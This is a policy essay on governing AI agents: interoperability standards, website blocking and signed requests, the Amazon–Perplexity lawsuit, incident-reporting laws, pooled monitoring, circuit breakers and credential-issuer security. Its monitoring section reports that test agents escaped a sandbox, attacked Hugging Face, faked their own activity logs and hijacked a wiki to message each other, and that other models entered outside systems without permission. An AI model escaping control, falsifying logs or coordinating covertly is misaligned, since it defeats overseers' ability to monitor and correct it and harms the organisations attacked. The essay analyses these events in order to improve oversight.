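AAIF announced four more projects on 22 October 2026, bringing the total from three at its launch to ten. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026) describes the additions:

- **Open Responses**, from OpenAI, is a common format for sending requests to different companies' models.
- **Agent Skills**, from Anthropic, packages instructions and files that an agent can load for a particular task.
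- **OpenEnv**, from Hugging Face, connects agents to environments in which they can train.
- **OpenSandbox**, from the Chinese company Alibaba, runs an agent's tasks in isolation from other systems.

The other six are MCP, A2A, goose, AGENTS.md and two programs that route agents' traffic (Agent Router and agentgateway). Membership also grew, from 146 in February to 305 in October.

These numbers show that companies want to be involved, but they are a poor guide to how much the projects are used. AAIF used to require wide use in production and maintainers from several organisations, but *Catch Them Early* (Surtani, 2026) announced a "Sandbox" category for promising projects that can't yet meet those conditions. This is sensible for such a young field, but it makes a place in the foundation a weaker sign of a project's quality.

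The evidence of use is better for A2A itself. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and Amazon all support it in their cloud services, and that Huawei has made it the standard way for its phone assistant to communicate with agents inside apps.

The range of projects also makes AAIF more important, because its members now oversee how an agent calls a model, finds instructions, uses tools and delegates work. Managing these parts together should help keep them compatible. But a dispute among eight companies could delay work on several of them at once, although the open licences would let that work continue elsewhere.

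### What a user can take to another agent

Shared protocols do not guarantee that a customer can easily switch agents. After a year, the bakery's agent might have recorded that the owner prefers recycled cardboard, never orders on Fridays and distrusts one of the suppliers. A new agent would lack this information, even if it supported the same protocols.

In December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the software company Notion published an open letter as part of a group called Interoperable Context (2026). They promise to support standards that let customers move "context" between agents, meaning the information that makes an agent useful to a particular person, including habits, preferences and trusted sources. They also promise to extend existing standards and to develop new ones together where none exist. Their examples include MCP, Agent Skills and AGENTS.md, so the group depends partly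 on AAIF's projects.

The letter then makes a large exception for conversation histories, memories and personalisation, which it accepts that users and platforms may expect to stay private within an agent or platform. But an agent learns habits and preferences mainly through conversations and stores them as memories. The bakery could take its documents and written instructions to a competing provider, though it could mostly do that already by copying files. It might lose its agent's knowledge of the Friday rule unless somebody had written the rule down.

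Privacy is a good reason to stop a platform from sharing these records without the user's consent, but not to refuse a user who asks for them. The letter could have made this distinction by committing each company to export a user's memories when the user asks.

The promise also sets no deadline, no compliance test and no penalty for breaking it, and it doesn't explain how the group will make decisions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were not among the collaborators listed on 7 December. Customers can judge the four companies against this public promise, but a customer who finds it hard to leave can't enforce it.

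### Refusing an agent at the door

Even an agent with perfect protocols and portable memories needs access to websites. Most site operators have no common carrier's duty to admit visitors, and they can block agents in several ways.

The oldest tool sites use to manage automated visitors is robots.txt, a file listing the pages they should avoid. Compliance is voluntary. Its designers had search engine crawlers in mind, and AI companies disagree about whether it applies to an agent that opens one page because a user asked for it. Sites can also block internet addresses, limit the number of requests, or set puzzles that are supposed to be hard for machines. These methods are crude because an agent running in the user's own browser has the same address as the user, and AI models have become good at the puzzles.

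A site might refuse agents for reasons that have little to do with competition. Agents can make far more requests than people, and the site pays for the computers that answer them. Ticket sellers want to stop one buyer from taking hundreds of seats. A news site that depends on advertising earns nothing when a reader sends an agent instead of visiting. A supplier may worry about disputes over orders that a customer's agent placed by mistake.

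### Signed requests

A site that wants some agents and not others needs to tell them apart. An automated visitor normally announces itself in a short line of text, which any program can fake. Web Bot Auth is a method of replacing that claim with a digital signature. Engineers from Cloudflare and Google drafted it, and an IETF working group took it up in 2025. It works as follows:

1. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key at a fixed address on its own website.
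2. When the agent requests a page, its software signs part of the request with the matching private key. It adds the address of the public key and a time at which the signature expires.
3. The receiving site, or a company that protects it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The site then applies its own policy, and can admit the agent, slow it down, ask for payment or block it.

The signature covers the site's name, so someone who copies the signature can't use it on another site. OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests this way, and Visa built its Trusted Agent Protocol on the same method.

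A valid signature shows which company sent the agent. It doesn't identify the user or show that the agent will behave well, so it proves much less than the credentials described earlier. Signatures also work better for agents that run on their operator's computers than for those that run on the user's. If a developer put the same private key in a million copies of a browser, somebody would soon extract it. A separate key for each copy would be safer, but it would let websites recognise the same user everywhere.

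Signing may not benefit the agent's developer either. Suppose that out of 100 shops, 10 block unknown bots but welcome signed ones, while 20 would block a particular developer's agent if they could recognise it. By signing, that developer would gain 10 shops and lose 20, so it would do better to let its agent pass as an ordinary browser. Honest identification will spread only if enough sites reward it or if hiding carries a legal risk.

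### Cloudflare as a gatekeeper

Anyone can publish a key for Web Bot Auth, and any site can check one without asking permission. Control over which agents get access is more concentrated, because few small shops will study a list of agents and decide on each. Many will leave the choice to the company that protects their site. Cloudflare, one such company, keeps its own lists of verified bots and signed agents and chooses the default settings. In July 2025 it changed its default for new customers' sites to block AI crawlers unless the customer chose to allow them.

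Site owners can change these settings, and many publishers had asked for stronger protection. Cloudflare also has an incentive to admit agents that its customers want, because a shop that loses sales may move to a competitor such as Akamai. But a shop can't easily detect sales it lost because Cloudflare blocked an agent. If Cloudflare wrongly classed a new developer's agent as abusive, the developer would lose access to millions of sites at once and would have to appeal to Cloudflare itself.

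Cloudflare also sells services for building and running agents, and a system through which sites can charge AI crawlers. This gives it an interest in whose agents succeed and in how much traffic passes through its systems. No evidence cited here suggests that it has favoured its own customers' agents. Google has a similar conflict as both a browser maker and a certificate authority, and the same remedies of published reasons and independent appeals would be reasonable for Cloudflare.

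### Amazon and Perplexity

The clearest legal test of a site's right to refuse AI agents concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet contains an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and buy them. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued in a federal court in California in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar state law.

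Amazon alleged that Perplexity's Comet browser hid its agent's activity by presenting itself as Google Chrome, and that Perplexity evaded a technical block within a day of Amazon introducing it in August 2025. Amazon argued that outside agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision on whether to allow them, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Perplexity replied that the agent is only the user's tool and so has the user's permissions. It accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business, which earned more than $56 billion in 2024 and depends on people looking at Amazon's pages.

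The dispute was over whose permission counts, since users had agreed to let Comet into their accounts but Amazon had refused. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win, because access with the user's permission but without Amazon's could still be unauthorised. She ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of the password-protected parts of the store. Later that month the federal appeals court for the region put the order on hold. Neither step settled the case, because the order was preliminary and reflected only the judge's early view of who was likely to win.

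An older ruling from the same appeals court supports Amazon. Power Ventures ran a service that collected people's messages from several social networks, with their consent. In 2016 the court held that Power had broken the law by continuing to enter Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. But in 2022, in a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, the court found that the hacking law probably does not apply to pages that anyone can open without a password. If the supplier objected, the bakery's agent could therefore probably still read a public price list without committing this offence, but it might commit the offence by logging in to order. The supplier could try to block the agent by technical means in either case.

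Amazon has also been on the other side of this argument. Its Buy for Me feature uses an agent to buy goods from other companies' websites. In January 2026, several small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Amazon said they could opt out. Under the rule Amazon wants for its own store, the retailers could argue that Amazon should have stayed away as soon as they objected, but they would first have to find out about the listings.

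### Agents loyal to their users

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect that if the companies that dominate search, communication and shopping also control people's agents, those "platform agents" will increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave the platforms. They favour "agent advocates", which users control and which act only in users' interests. To make such agents possible, they call for public access to computing power and capable models that no platform owns, open standards for interoperability and safety, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

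The last of these is necessary because an agent can do little for its user if websites block it. Suppose twenty suppliers sell the boxes the bakery needs, and the cheapest charges 270 euros. A platform's own agent might consider only the six that pay the platform a commission, and the cheapest of those charges 290. The bakery would pay 20 euros too much on each order and might never know. An independent agent could find the better price, but only if the other suppliers' sites let it in.

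An agent can be loyal to its user and still harm other people, for example by buying 500 concert tickets for a tout. A website can't inspect an agent to find out what it will do, so it has a legitimate interest in knowing who is responsible for the agent and in limiting how much it can take. The argument for agent advocates is therefore strongest when the advocate identifies itself, and Perplexity's case would have been more sympathetic if its Comet browser had identified itself openly.

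### Open and closed markets for agents

In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) connect this dispute to market structure. They imagine assistant agents that work for consumers and service agents that work for businesses. Interactions between the two are unscripted if the agents can discuss anything without a programmer having planned the exchange, and unrestricted if any assistant can deal with any business. Better models and protocols such as A2A make interactions unscripted, but whether they are unrestricted depends on who controls access.

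The paper's two main scenarios are an open "web of agents" and a set of "agentic walled gardens", in which an assistant can reach only the businesses that its owner has approved. An open market would let a small supplier reach customers without paying a platform to be seen. Walled gardens have advantages too. The owner can vet sellers and offer refunds, which many consumers would value. It also has a stronger incentive to invest if competitors can't use the results.

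A shop can exclude an agent, and the company behind a popular agent can leave out a shop. Rules that forced shops to admit every agent could help the largest agent companies, because shops would have less power to bargain over fees if they couldn't refuse.

It makes most sense to judge a company's refusal to admit agents by the company's size and its reason. If one of twenty box suppliers turns away agents, the bakery can use another, and the supplier should not have to explain itself. A marketplace that many sellers and buyers can't avoid is different, especially if it admits its own agent. A rule like the Carterfone one would let it refuse agents that hide their identity or overload its computers, but not those that merely compete with its own. Imposing such a duty would in practice take an interoperability law, because a standards consortium has no power over its members' shops. Amazon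 and Cloudflare sit on AAIF's board, and they can support open protocols there without giving up control over which agents they let in.

### Could governments set the protocols?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is the most obvious international body to host a government-led standard. Governments vote there, so countries with no company among AAIF's Platinum members would have a say that they lack in AAIF. ITU recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into law.

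The ITU's record with internet protocols is discouraging. In 2019 Huawei and other Chinese organisations proposed that it develop "New IP", a redesign of the protocols that carry internet traffic. Western governments and members of the IETF objected that existing standards bodies already did this work, and some feared that the design would make state control easier. The ITU did not adopt the proposal. A similar proposal for agents would probably divide governments in the same way, and companies would already have built on MCP and A2A.

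The Chinese government can act more directly at home because it can make technical standards compulsory and give orders to individual companies. In September 2021 the industry ministry told the country's largest internet companies to stop blocking links to one another's services. Tencent's messaging app WeChat, which had long blocked links to Alibaba's shops, began to relax its restrictions within days. No American regulator has forced a comparable change so quickly.

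The order did not settle access for agents. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a phone assistant that operated other companies' apps by reading the screen and tapping on it, much as Comet operates websites. WeChat and several banking and shopping apps soon restricted it, and ByteDance removed some of the assistant's abilities. By August 2026 WeChat was instead working with Huawei and other phone makers to let their assistants send messages and start calls over A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation says this requires "dual authorization", which presumably means both the user and the app must authorize it.

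Chinese companies turned to a protocol that began at Google and belongs to an American foundation, although Huawei's Gold membership gives it only a share of a board seat. The arrangement also favours the platform on the question in the Amazon case, since an assistant cannot get access without WeChat's approval. Users get a safer and more reliable connection than with an assistant that taps on the screen, but they can choose only assistants that Tencent accepts.

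## Monitoring agents and stopping them in an emergency

A protocol will deliver an order correctly even if a hijacked agent placed it, so somebody has to monitor agents and be able to stop them. The bakery's owner, the company that developed the agent and a body that hears from many developers would each notice different problems.

### Three views of the same agent

A bakery owner knows what the bakery needs. If the bakery's agent orders 4,000 boxes instead of 400, the owner will see that something is wrong, while a stranger reading the log might not. But the owner sees only one agent, and may check its orders just once a week.

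The developer sees many customers' agents. If 300 of them start paying the same new account one morning, it may spot the pattern before any customer does, and it can withdraw the faulty version from all of them. But it can't see its competitors' agents. Suppose an attacker diverts payments from 50 agents, ten from each of five developers, and each developer investigates only when 20 of its agents do the same odd thing. No developer investigates, because each sees only ten cases, but an organization that added up the five counts would see all 50.

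As explained earlier, developers have little commercial reason to pay for this third kind of monitoring. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda known as the Singapore Consensus, make it a priority to monitor groups of deployed agents for coordinated misuse. They add that practices for managing many agents together are less mature than some practices for managing a single agent.

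### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing shows how evidence can be split between companies. It took place between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, told the police, and made it public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

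OpenAI (2026) says its own security team had also found anomalous activity. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently learned only from Hugging Face's disclosure that its agents had attacked another company, and then connected that attack with a breach of its own systems. OpenAI had records of the misbehaving agents, while Hugging Face had records of an attacker it couldn't identify.

OpenAI traced the attack because it held the test records. A registry would have helped Hugging Face only if the agents had presented their identifiers, which agents that have escaped from a test are unlikely to do. Hugging Face tried to analyse its own evidence, more than 17,000 recorded events, with leading commercial AI models, but The Record reports that the models' safety filters blocked the work because the records contained attack commands. Hugging Face had to use a model it could run on its own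 computers instead. Developers could prevent such blocks by approving trusted investigators before an emergency.

Two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later examined the agents' behaviour. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A monitor should therefore keep its records where the agents can't change them. The review covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The reviewers agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how it handled the incident, so the public learned much more about what the agents did than about why the company failed to stop them.

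### Who had a duty to report it

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) limits the term to four kinds of event:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this causes death or injury
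- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, results in harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The fourth kind excludes tests designed to produce the deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites this exclusion as one reason OpenAI did not have to report the incident. Whether the exclusion applies is debatable, since OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, not deception. But nobody was hurt, and even without the exclusion, the state would have had to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never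 meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The European Union's duty is broader. Article 55 of its AI Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI has notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach and of a separate incident from the spring, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki to pass messages to one another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the European Commission would not say when it received the wiki report, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI sent it promptly.

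| Law | When it applies | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Without undue delay | EU AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |

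New York's 72-hour deadline starts once a developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The shorter deadline may make little difference to a case like Hugging Face's, because New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California. An Illinois law modelled on both states' laws takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will also require outside audits from 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

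A second EU duty, in Article 73, covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. Amendments have since postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The postponed rules include the high-risk classification, so the Article 73 duty will probably have little effect before those dates, even though it is in a different chapter.

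Members of the public can also use California's reporting portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A victim could file a report without knowing whose agent was responsible, but the state is required to review only developers' reports. All of these reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the state will produce a yearly summary without company names.

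The rules may soon become stricter. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The next month the governor ordered new safety rules, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### Why American pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

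The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, the space agency, to collect the reports. NASA also does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976, funded largely by the FAA.

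NASA's analysts read each report, call the pilot if they need more detail, and then remove everything that could identify the people involved. They send out warnings about hazards. The FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, except for accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided the violation was unintentional and the pilot has a clean recent record. NASA has received more than two million reports. They don't show how common each mistake is, because pilots choose what to report. Airlines must separately report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates the causes.

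AI could use the same division, with a legal duty to report serious harm and a protected channel for near misses. But removing names would hide less than in aviation, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of leading AI developers. A competitor might be able to guess the company from a description of the incident. Individual engineers are in a position more like the pilots'. California protects employees who report dangers, but Morrison Foerster says New York's law has no such protection.

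### How pooled monitoring could work

Incident reports arrive after somebody has recognised a problem. The pooling of anonymised records that Chan proposes, which he calls "federated monitoring", could reveal one sooner. He doesn't specify a design, but one might work as follows:

1. Each developer's software looks for unusual events, such as an agent suddenly paying an unfamiliar account.
2. The developer submits a short record with the type of event, the hour, the model's version and the account involved. It leaves out the customer's name and the conversation.
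3. Before sending the record, it replaces the account number with a code. All the developers use the same secret key to make these codes, so the same account always produces the same code.
4. An independent group of analysts looks for codes that several developers have reported.
5. When the analysts find a match, they ask those developers for details and warn everyone who could be affected.
6. Developers withdraw faulty agents, payment companies hold suspicious payments, and websites block the traffic.

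The analysts should not hold the key, because anyone who did could run every possible account number through it and find out which account each code stood for. Even without the key, they might recognise a customer from an unusual purchase in a small town. Rounding the times to the nearest day would make this harder, but the analysts might then miss an attack that lasted an hour. Chan also warns that academic and independent researchers may not get access to monitoring data, which they would need to check whether the system worked.

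The Frontier Model Forum's information sharing is more limited, because a member can share only what it has already noticed. OpenAI could not have warned the other members about an attack on Hugging Face if it did not know the attack had happened. A pooled system might have matched OpenAI's internal anomaly with the attack, but only if Hugging Face had been submitting records too. Such a system would therefore need to include likely victims, such as websites and hosting companies, as members.

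Chan compares federated monitoring with the US Financial Stability Oversight Council. Before the 2008 financial crisis, each American regulator supervised its own kind of firm, and none was responsible for risks that spread from one kind of firm to another. The insurer AIG, for example, had promised to cover banks' losses on mortgage debt and needed a government rescue when it couldn't pay. Congress created the council in 2010. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, the heads of the main financial regulators have votes, and a research office funded by fees on large financial companies collects data for it.

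The council's record suggests that gathering information is easier than acting on it. The council can place a company that isn't a bank under the central bank's supervision, and it did so with AIG, MetLife and two others. MetLife persuaded a court to overturn the decision in 2016, and the council had released the other three by the end of 2018. A similar body for agents would need clear legal grounds for acting, or a company it tried to restrain could fight it in court for years while the company's agents kept running.

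### Circuit breakers and false alarms

A circuit breaker is a rule, agreed in advance, that pauses activity when a measurable warning sign passes a threshold. For example, a rule might require payment companies to hold all agents' payments to an account for 30 minutes if three developers report it within an hour. The rule also has to state who can end the pause early.

Stock markets have the longest experience with emergency halts. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%. A year later the exchanges adopted a one-hour halt for a fall of 250 points, which was then about 12% of the index. By October 1997 they had raised the threshold to 350 points, but shares had risen so much that trading stopped after a fall of less than 5%. The exchanges switched to percentages the following year. As the number of agents grew, a threshold of 10,000 suspicious payments an hour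 would become outdated in the same way.

Since 2013, American stock trading has stopped for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The 7% halt happened four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. Much shorter pauses may also help. During the Flash Crash of 2010, a futures exchange in Chicago automatically paused one heavily traded contract for five seconds, and its price soon began to recover.

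China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time less than half an hour after opening. Many observers thought that traders had rushed to sell before a halt could trap them, which made a halt more likely. The regulator then suspended the rule. Users who feared a pause might likewise tell their agents to act quickly before it began.

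Pausing agents would be harder than pausing a market. Agents have no equivalent of a share index that everyone can see and use to decide when to pause. A trader still owns the same shares during a halt, but an agent might stop after paying a supplier and before confirming the delivery address.

False alarms could be expensive. Suppose pausing two million agents for an hour costs users 3 euros per agent, or 6 million euros. If the pause would prevent 150 million euros of damage in a real attack, it is worth ordering whenever the chance that the attack is real exceeds 4%. Now suppose an automatic monitor checks for attacks every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year, and wrongly raises the alarm in one check out of a thousand. The monitor would cause about 53 needless pauses a year, costing users about 315 million euros. Companies would probably switch it off well before the year was over. An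 attacker could also set off the alarm deliberately to shut down a competitor or a whole market.

These drawbacks are a good reason to start with narrow pauses. An automatic alarm could hold payments to one account or suspend one version of one agent, and a person could then decide whether to stop more. Payment and hosting companies would have to enforce the pause, because a hijacked agent might ignore an order to stop.

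### Outside assessors

Letting outsiders examine a developer's internal work can also improve oversight. METR and Redwood Research could study the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI chose to admit them. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors and to disclose, in a published report on each new model, how far assessors were involved, but it doesn't require them to hire any. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, according to Mission Local. California's governor vetoed it in September 2024.

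American bank examiners have a stronger position because they are public officials with legal powers, and a bank can't dismiss them. An assessor who needs a company's permission may be reluctant to criticise it, since the company could refuse access next time. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should reduce this problem, because the developers they cover will have to use an auditor. An auditor will still be more independent if the developer can't choose or dismiss it.

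### Model deployment cards

Hadfield and colleagues propose that companies regularly publish a "model deployment card" on how their models behave in use. Most existing reports rely on pre-release tests, which can miss rare behaviour. One part of the card would cover use by customers, including misuse, successful attempts to get around safeguards, and incidents the company reported to the police. The other would cover use inside the company, including agents' attempts to escape or collude and the number of employees with access to the model's weights.

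Companies could publish the cards after each financial quarter and give the more sensitive figures only to auditors or regulators. Hadfield and colleagues expect the cost to be modest because developers already have most of the data. They hope that no law will be needed at first because once one company publishes a card, others will feel pressure to follow.

The cards would be useful for following trends but too slow for emergencies. A card for the third quarter of 2026 would have appeared at least eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The figures could also mislead if companies inspect different shares of their agents' work. Suppose one company inspects a tenth of its agents' work and finds 40 escape attempts, while another inspects all of its agents' work and finds 200. If the first company's sample was typical, its agents made about 400 attempts, twice as many as the second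 company's, even though it reported fewer. Each card should therefore state how much the company inspected, and outside assessors could check the figures.

### The case for a public monitor

A public monitor could require every developer to submit records, including those that would rather let others pay for monitoring. It could also give victims a single place to report an attack by an unknown agent. The Hugging Face case shows the value of prompting companies to look for problems. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its past work, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, and both Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems without permission. A monitor with the power to order such reviews would not have to wait for a victim to come forward.

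The monitor would also hold records of agents' activity, which can show what people buy, what they read and whom they contact. A government could be tempted to use these records for tax enforcement or policing. The law could forbid that, much as the FAA's rules protect pilots' reports. It would be safer still to give the monitor only coded records of suspicious events and leave the rest with the developers.

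Confidentiality encourages companies to report but can keep warnings from the people who need them. OpenAI connected the two breaches because Hugging Face had published its account. If Hugging Face had told only a confidential office, OpenAI might have learned of the attack much later, or not at all. The monitor would therefore need a duty to warn others quickly, without naming the victim unless the victim agreed.

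Governments also have few people who can do this work. The EU team that enforces the rules on advanced models has 38 members (McNeil 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*), or 36 according to The Next Web, and it has to supervise several of the world's largest companies. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can get access to models to evaluate them, order companies to reduce risks and, in serious cases, request that they withdraw a model. But the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions, which would be far too slow if agents were emptying bank accounts.

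In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's law as a way to produce more evidence about AI's risks, because lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad policies and those who wait may leave people unprotected. Companies design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise, and the state can check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues say that California still needs more capacity for evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. Better funding would help with evaluation. New York plans to charge large developers for the cost of its new office, which could pay for specialists without competing for tax money. But more staff would not give the state the information it lacks while an attack like the one on Hugging Face falls outside the duty to report.

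## Security, oversight and accountability under each form of control

The damage from an attack depends partly on how many organisations can vouch for agents and which agents each may vouch for. A government would probably run a single registry for its country. A private market could have dozens of credential issuers, which would give attackers more targets, though each might be less valuable.

### One issuer or fifty

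Suppose each issuer has a 1% chance per year of a break-in that lets an attacker sign false credentials. With fifty independent issuers, the chance of at least one such break-in in a given year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%.

If any issuer can vouch for any agent, an attacker who breaks into one issuer can impersonate every agent. Web certificates had this weakness when an attacker used DigiNotar, a certificate issuer, to impersonate Google. If fifty issuers replaced a single issuer with a 1% yearly risk of a break-in, each would need a yearly risk of about 0.02%, one-fiftieth of the single issuer's, to keep the overall risk at 1%.

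The result changes if each of the fifty issuers may vouch only for its own 2% of principals and suppliers reject anything else it signs. A break-in somewhere among them is just as likely as before, but it harms the bakery only if it happens at the bakery's own issuer.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of at least one break-in | Yearly chance that an attacker can impersonate the bakery | Share of principals at risk from one break-in |
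|---|---|---|---|
| One issuer | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Fifty issuers, each for any agent | 39.5% | 39.5% | 100% |
| Fifty issuers, each for its own 2% | 39.5% | 1% | 2% |

With a million principals, the single issuer would fail about once a century and put all of them at risk, while one of the fifty limited issuers would fail about once every two years and put 20,000 at risk. Either way, an average of 10,000 principals a year would be at risk. The smaller failures are easier to survive, because suppliers could check 20,000 principals by other means for a week, but not all million.

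Suppliers would need an agreed list of which issuer may vouch for whom, and an attacker who altered the list could undo the protection. But the list would rarely change and suppliers could keep copies, so it should be easier to protect than an issuer that signs credentials constantly.

Limited scope is a disadvantage when an issuer merely breaks down, because its principals can't go elsewhere. Allowing two issuers to vouch for each principal would help. If each were down for nine hours a year, at independent times, both would be down together for about half a minute a year. But the yearly risk of impersonation would rise from 1% to about 2%. A hospital that orders medicines through an agent might accept that risk to avoid outages. The bakery has less reason to, because it can probably wait nine hours for boxes.

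### Estonia's flawed identity cards

These figures assume that issuers fail independently, which may not be true if they buy the same parts. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in a chip made by the German company Infineon that could eventually have let an attacker calculate a device's private key from its public key. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) puts the number of affected chips at 1 billion or more worldwide, some of them in identity documents from Austria, Brazil, Malaysia and other countries. If fifty issuers had used that chip, the flaw could have exposed all of them at once, and limits on each issuer's scope would not have helped.

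Estonia had used the chip in about 800,000 identity cards, held by more than half its population. The researchers warned the government on 30 August, and the government told the public six days later, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017). The government had no evidence that anyone had misused the flaw. But a stolen key would have let an attacker sign documents in the cardholder's name, and nearly 5,000 public and private services relied on the cards.

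The state suspended the cards' certificates at midnight on 3 November, about nine weeks after the warning. In *Eight steps to renew ID-card certificates* (2017), the bank SEB told its customers that an affected card would remain valid as physical identification but could not be used to log in to the bank or sign documents. According to a notice from the Police and Border Guard Board, its director general made the decision to suspend the certificates. A single official could therefore suspend the certificates on every vulnerable card, which would have been harder if dozens of private issuers had each had to agree.

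Cardholders could repair their cards from home with a card reader and new software, because the cards already contained more than one set of cryptographic software and could switch to a method without the flaw. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports that a month after the state suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, people had updated only about 330,000. A similar repair should be quicker for AI agents, since an agent's software could fetch a new key without waiting for its owner. But if the bakery's owner had signed the agent's mandate with a flawed card, the owner would have to sign it again.

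Estonia's government controlled the identity scheme but not its chip. The authority says it had expected to rely on warnings from vendors and international notification systems, but these failed. It also points out that governments can't fully fix a technology if they are only its customers. *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (Schneier, 2017) quotes a recommendation to depend less on one identity platform and encourage several alternatives. Alternatives for agents would need different chips and software as well as different owners.

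### Three hours without Cloudflare

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused it to write duplicate entries into a file that the company's software uses to recognise bots. The file doubled in size and exceeded the software's fixed limit, so the software crashed when it read the file. Cloudflare (2025) reports that most of its core traffic stopped flowing for about three hours, in its worst outage since 2019.

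SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) says the online shopping platform Shopify also reportedly had problems. A single file could therefore have made both an AI agent and the shop it was trying to buy from fail at once, even though the two were unconnected.

On Cloudflare's older system, every visitor instead received a bot score of zero, so sites that used the scores to block bots would have turned away many legitimate visitors. Most customers could not log in to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare test that had also failed. An agent registry should let suppliers switch off its checks without going through the registry.

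Cloudflare refreshes the file every few minutes to respond quickly to new attacks, so the mistake also spread quickly across its whole network. The company has since promised to check its own configuration files as carefully as it checks users' input and to add more ways to switch off a faulty feature. A registry could also send each update to 1% of suppliers first, although an urgent revocation might have to skip that step.

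Joint ownership would not necessarily have prevented such an error. DENIC, a German cooperative of internet companies, runs the registry for names ending in .de. On 5 May 2026 it replaced the keys it uses to sign the registry's answers. According to DENIC's *Final Report* (2026), faulty code created three different keys under the same identifier, and the registry published only one of them. About two-thirds of its signatures therefore failed, and many people could not reach .de websites for about three hours.

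Outside auditors had examined DENIC's system beforehand. The tests missed the fault because it occurred only with several signing devices, and the test system had only one. Once the keys were in use, three monitoring tools detected the bad signatures, but DENIC did not process their alerts correctly, so nobody intervened in time.

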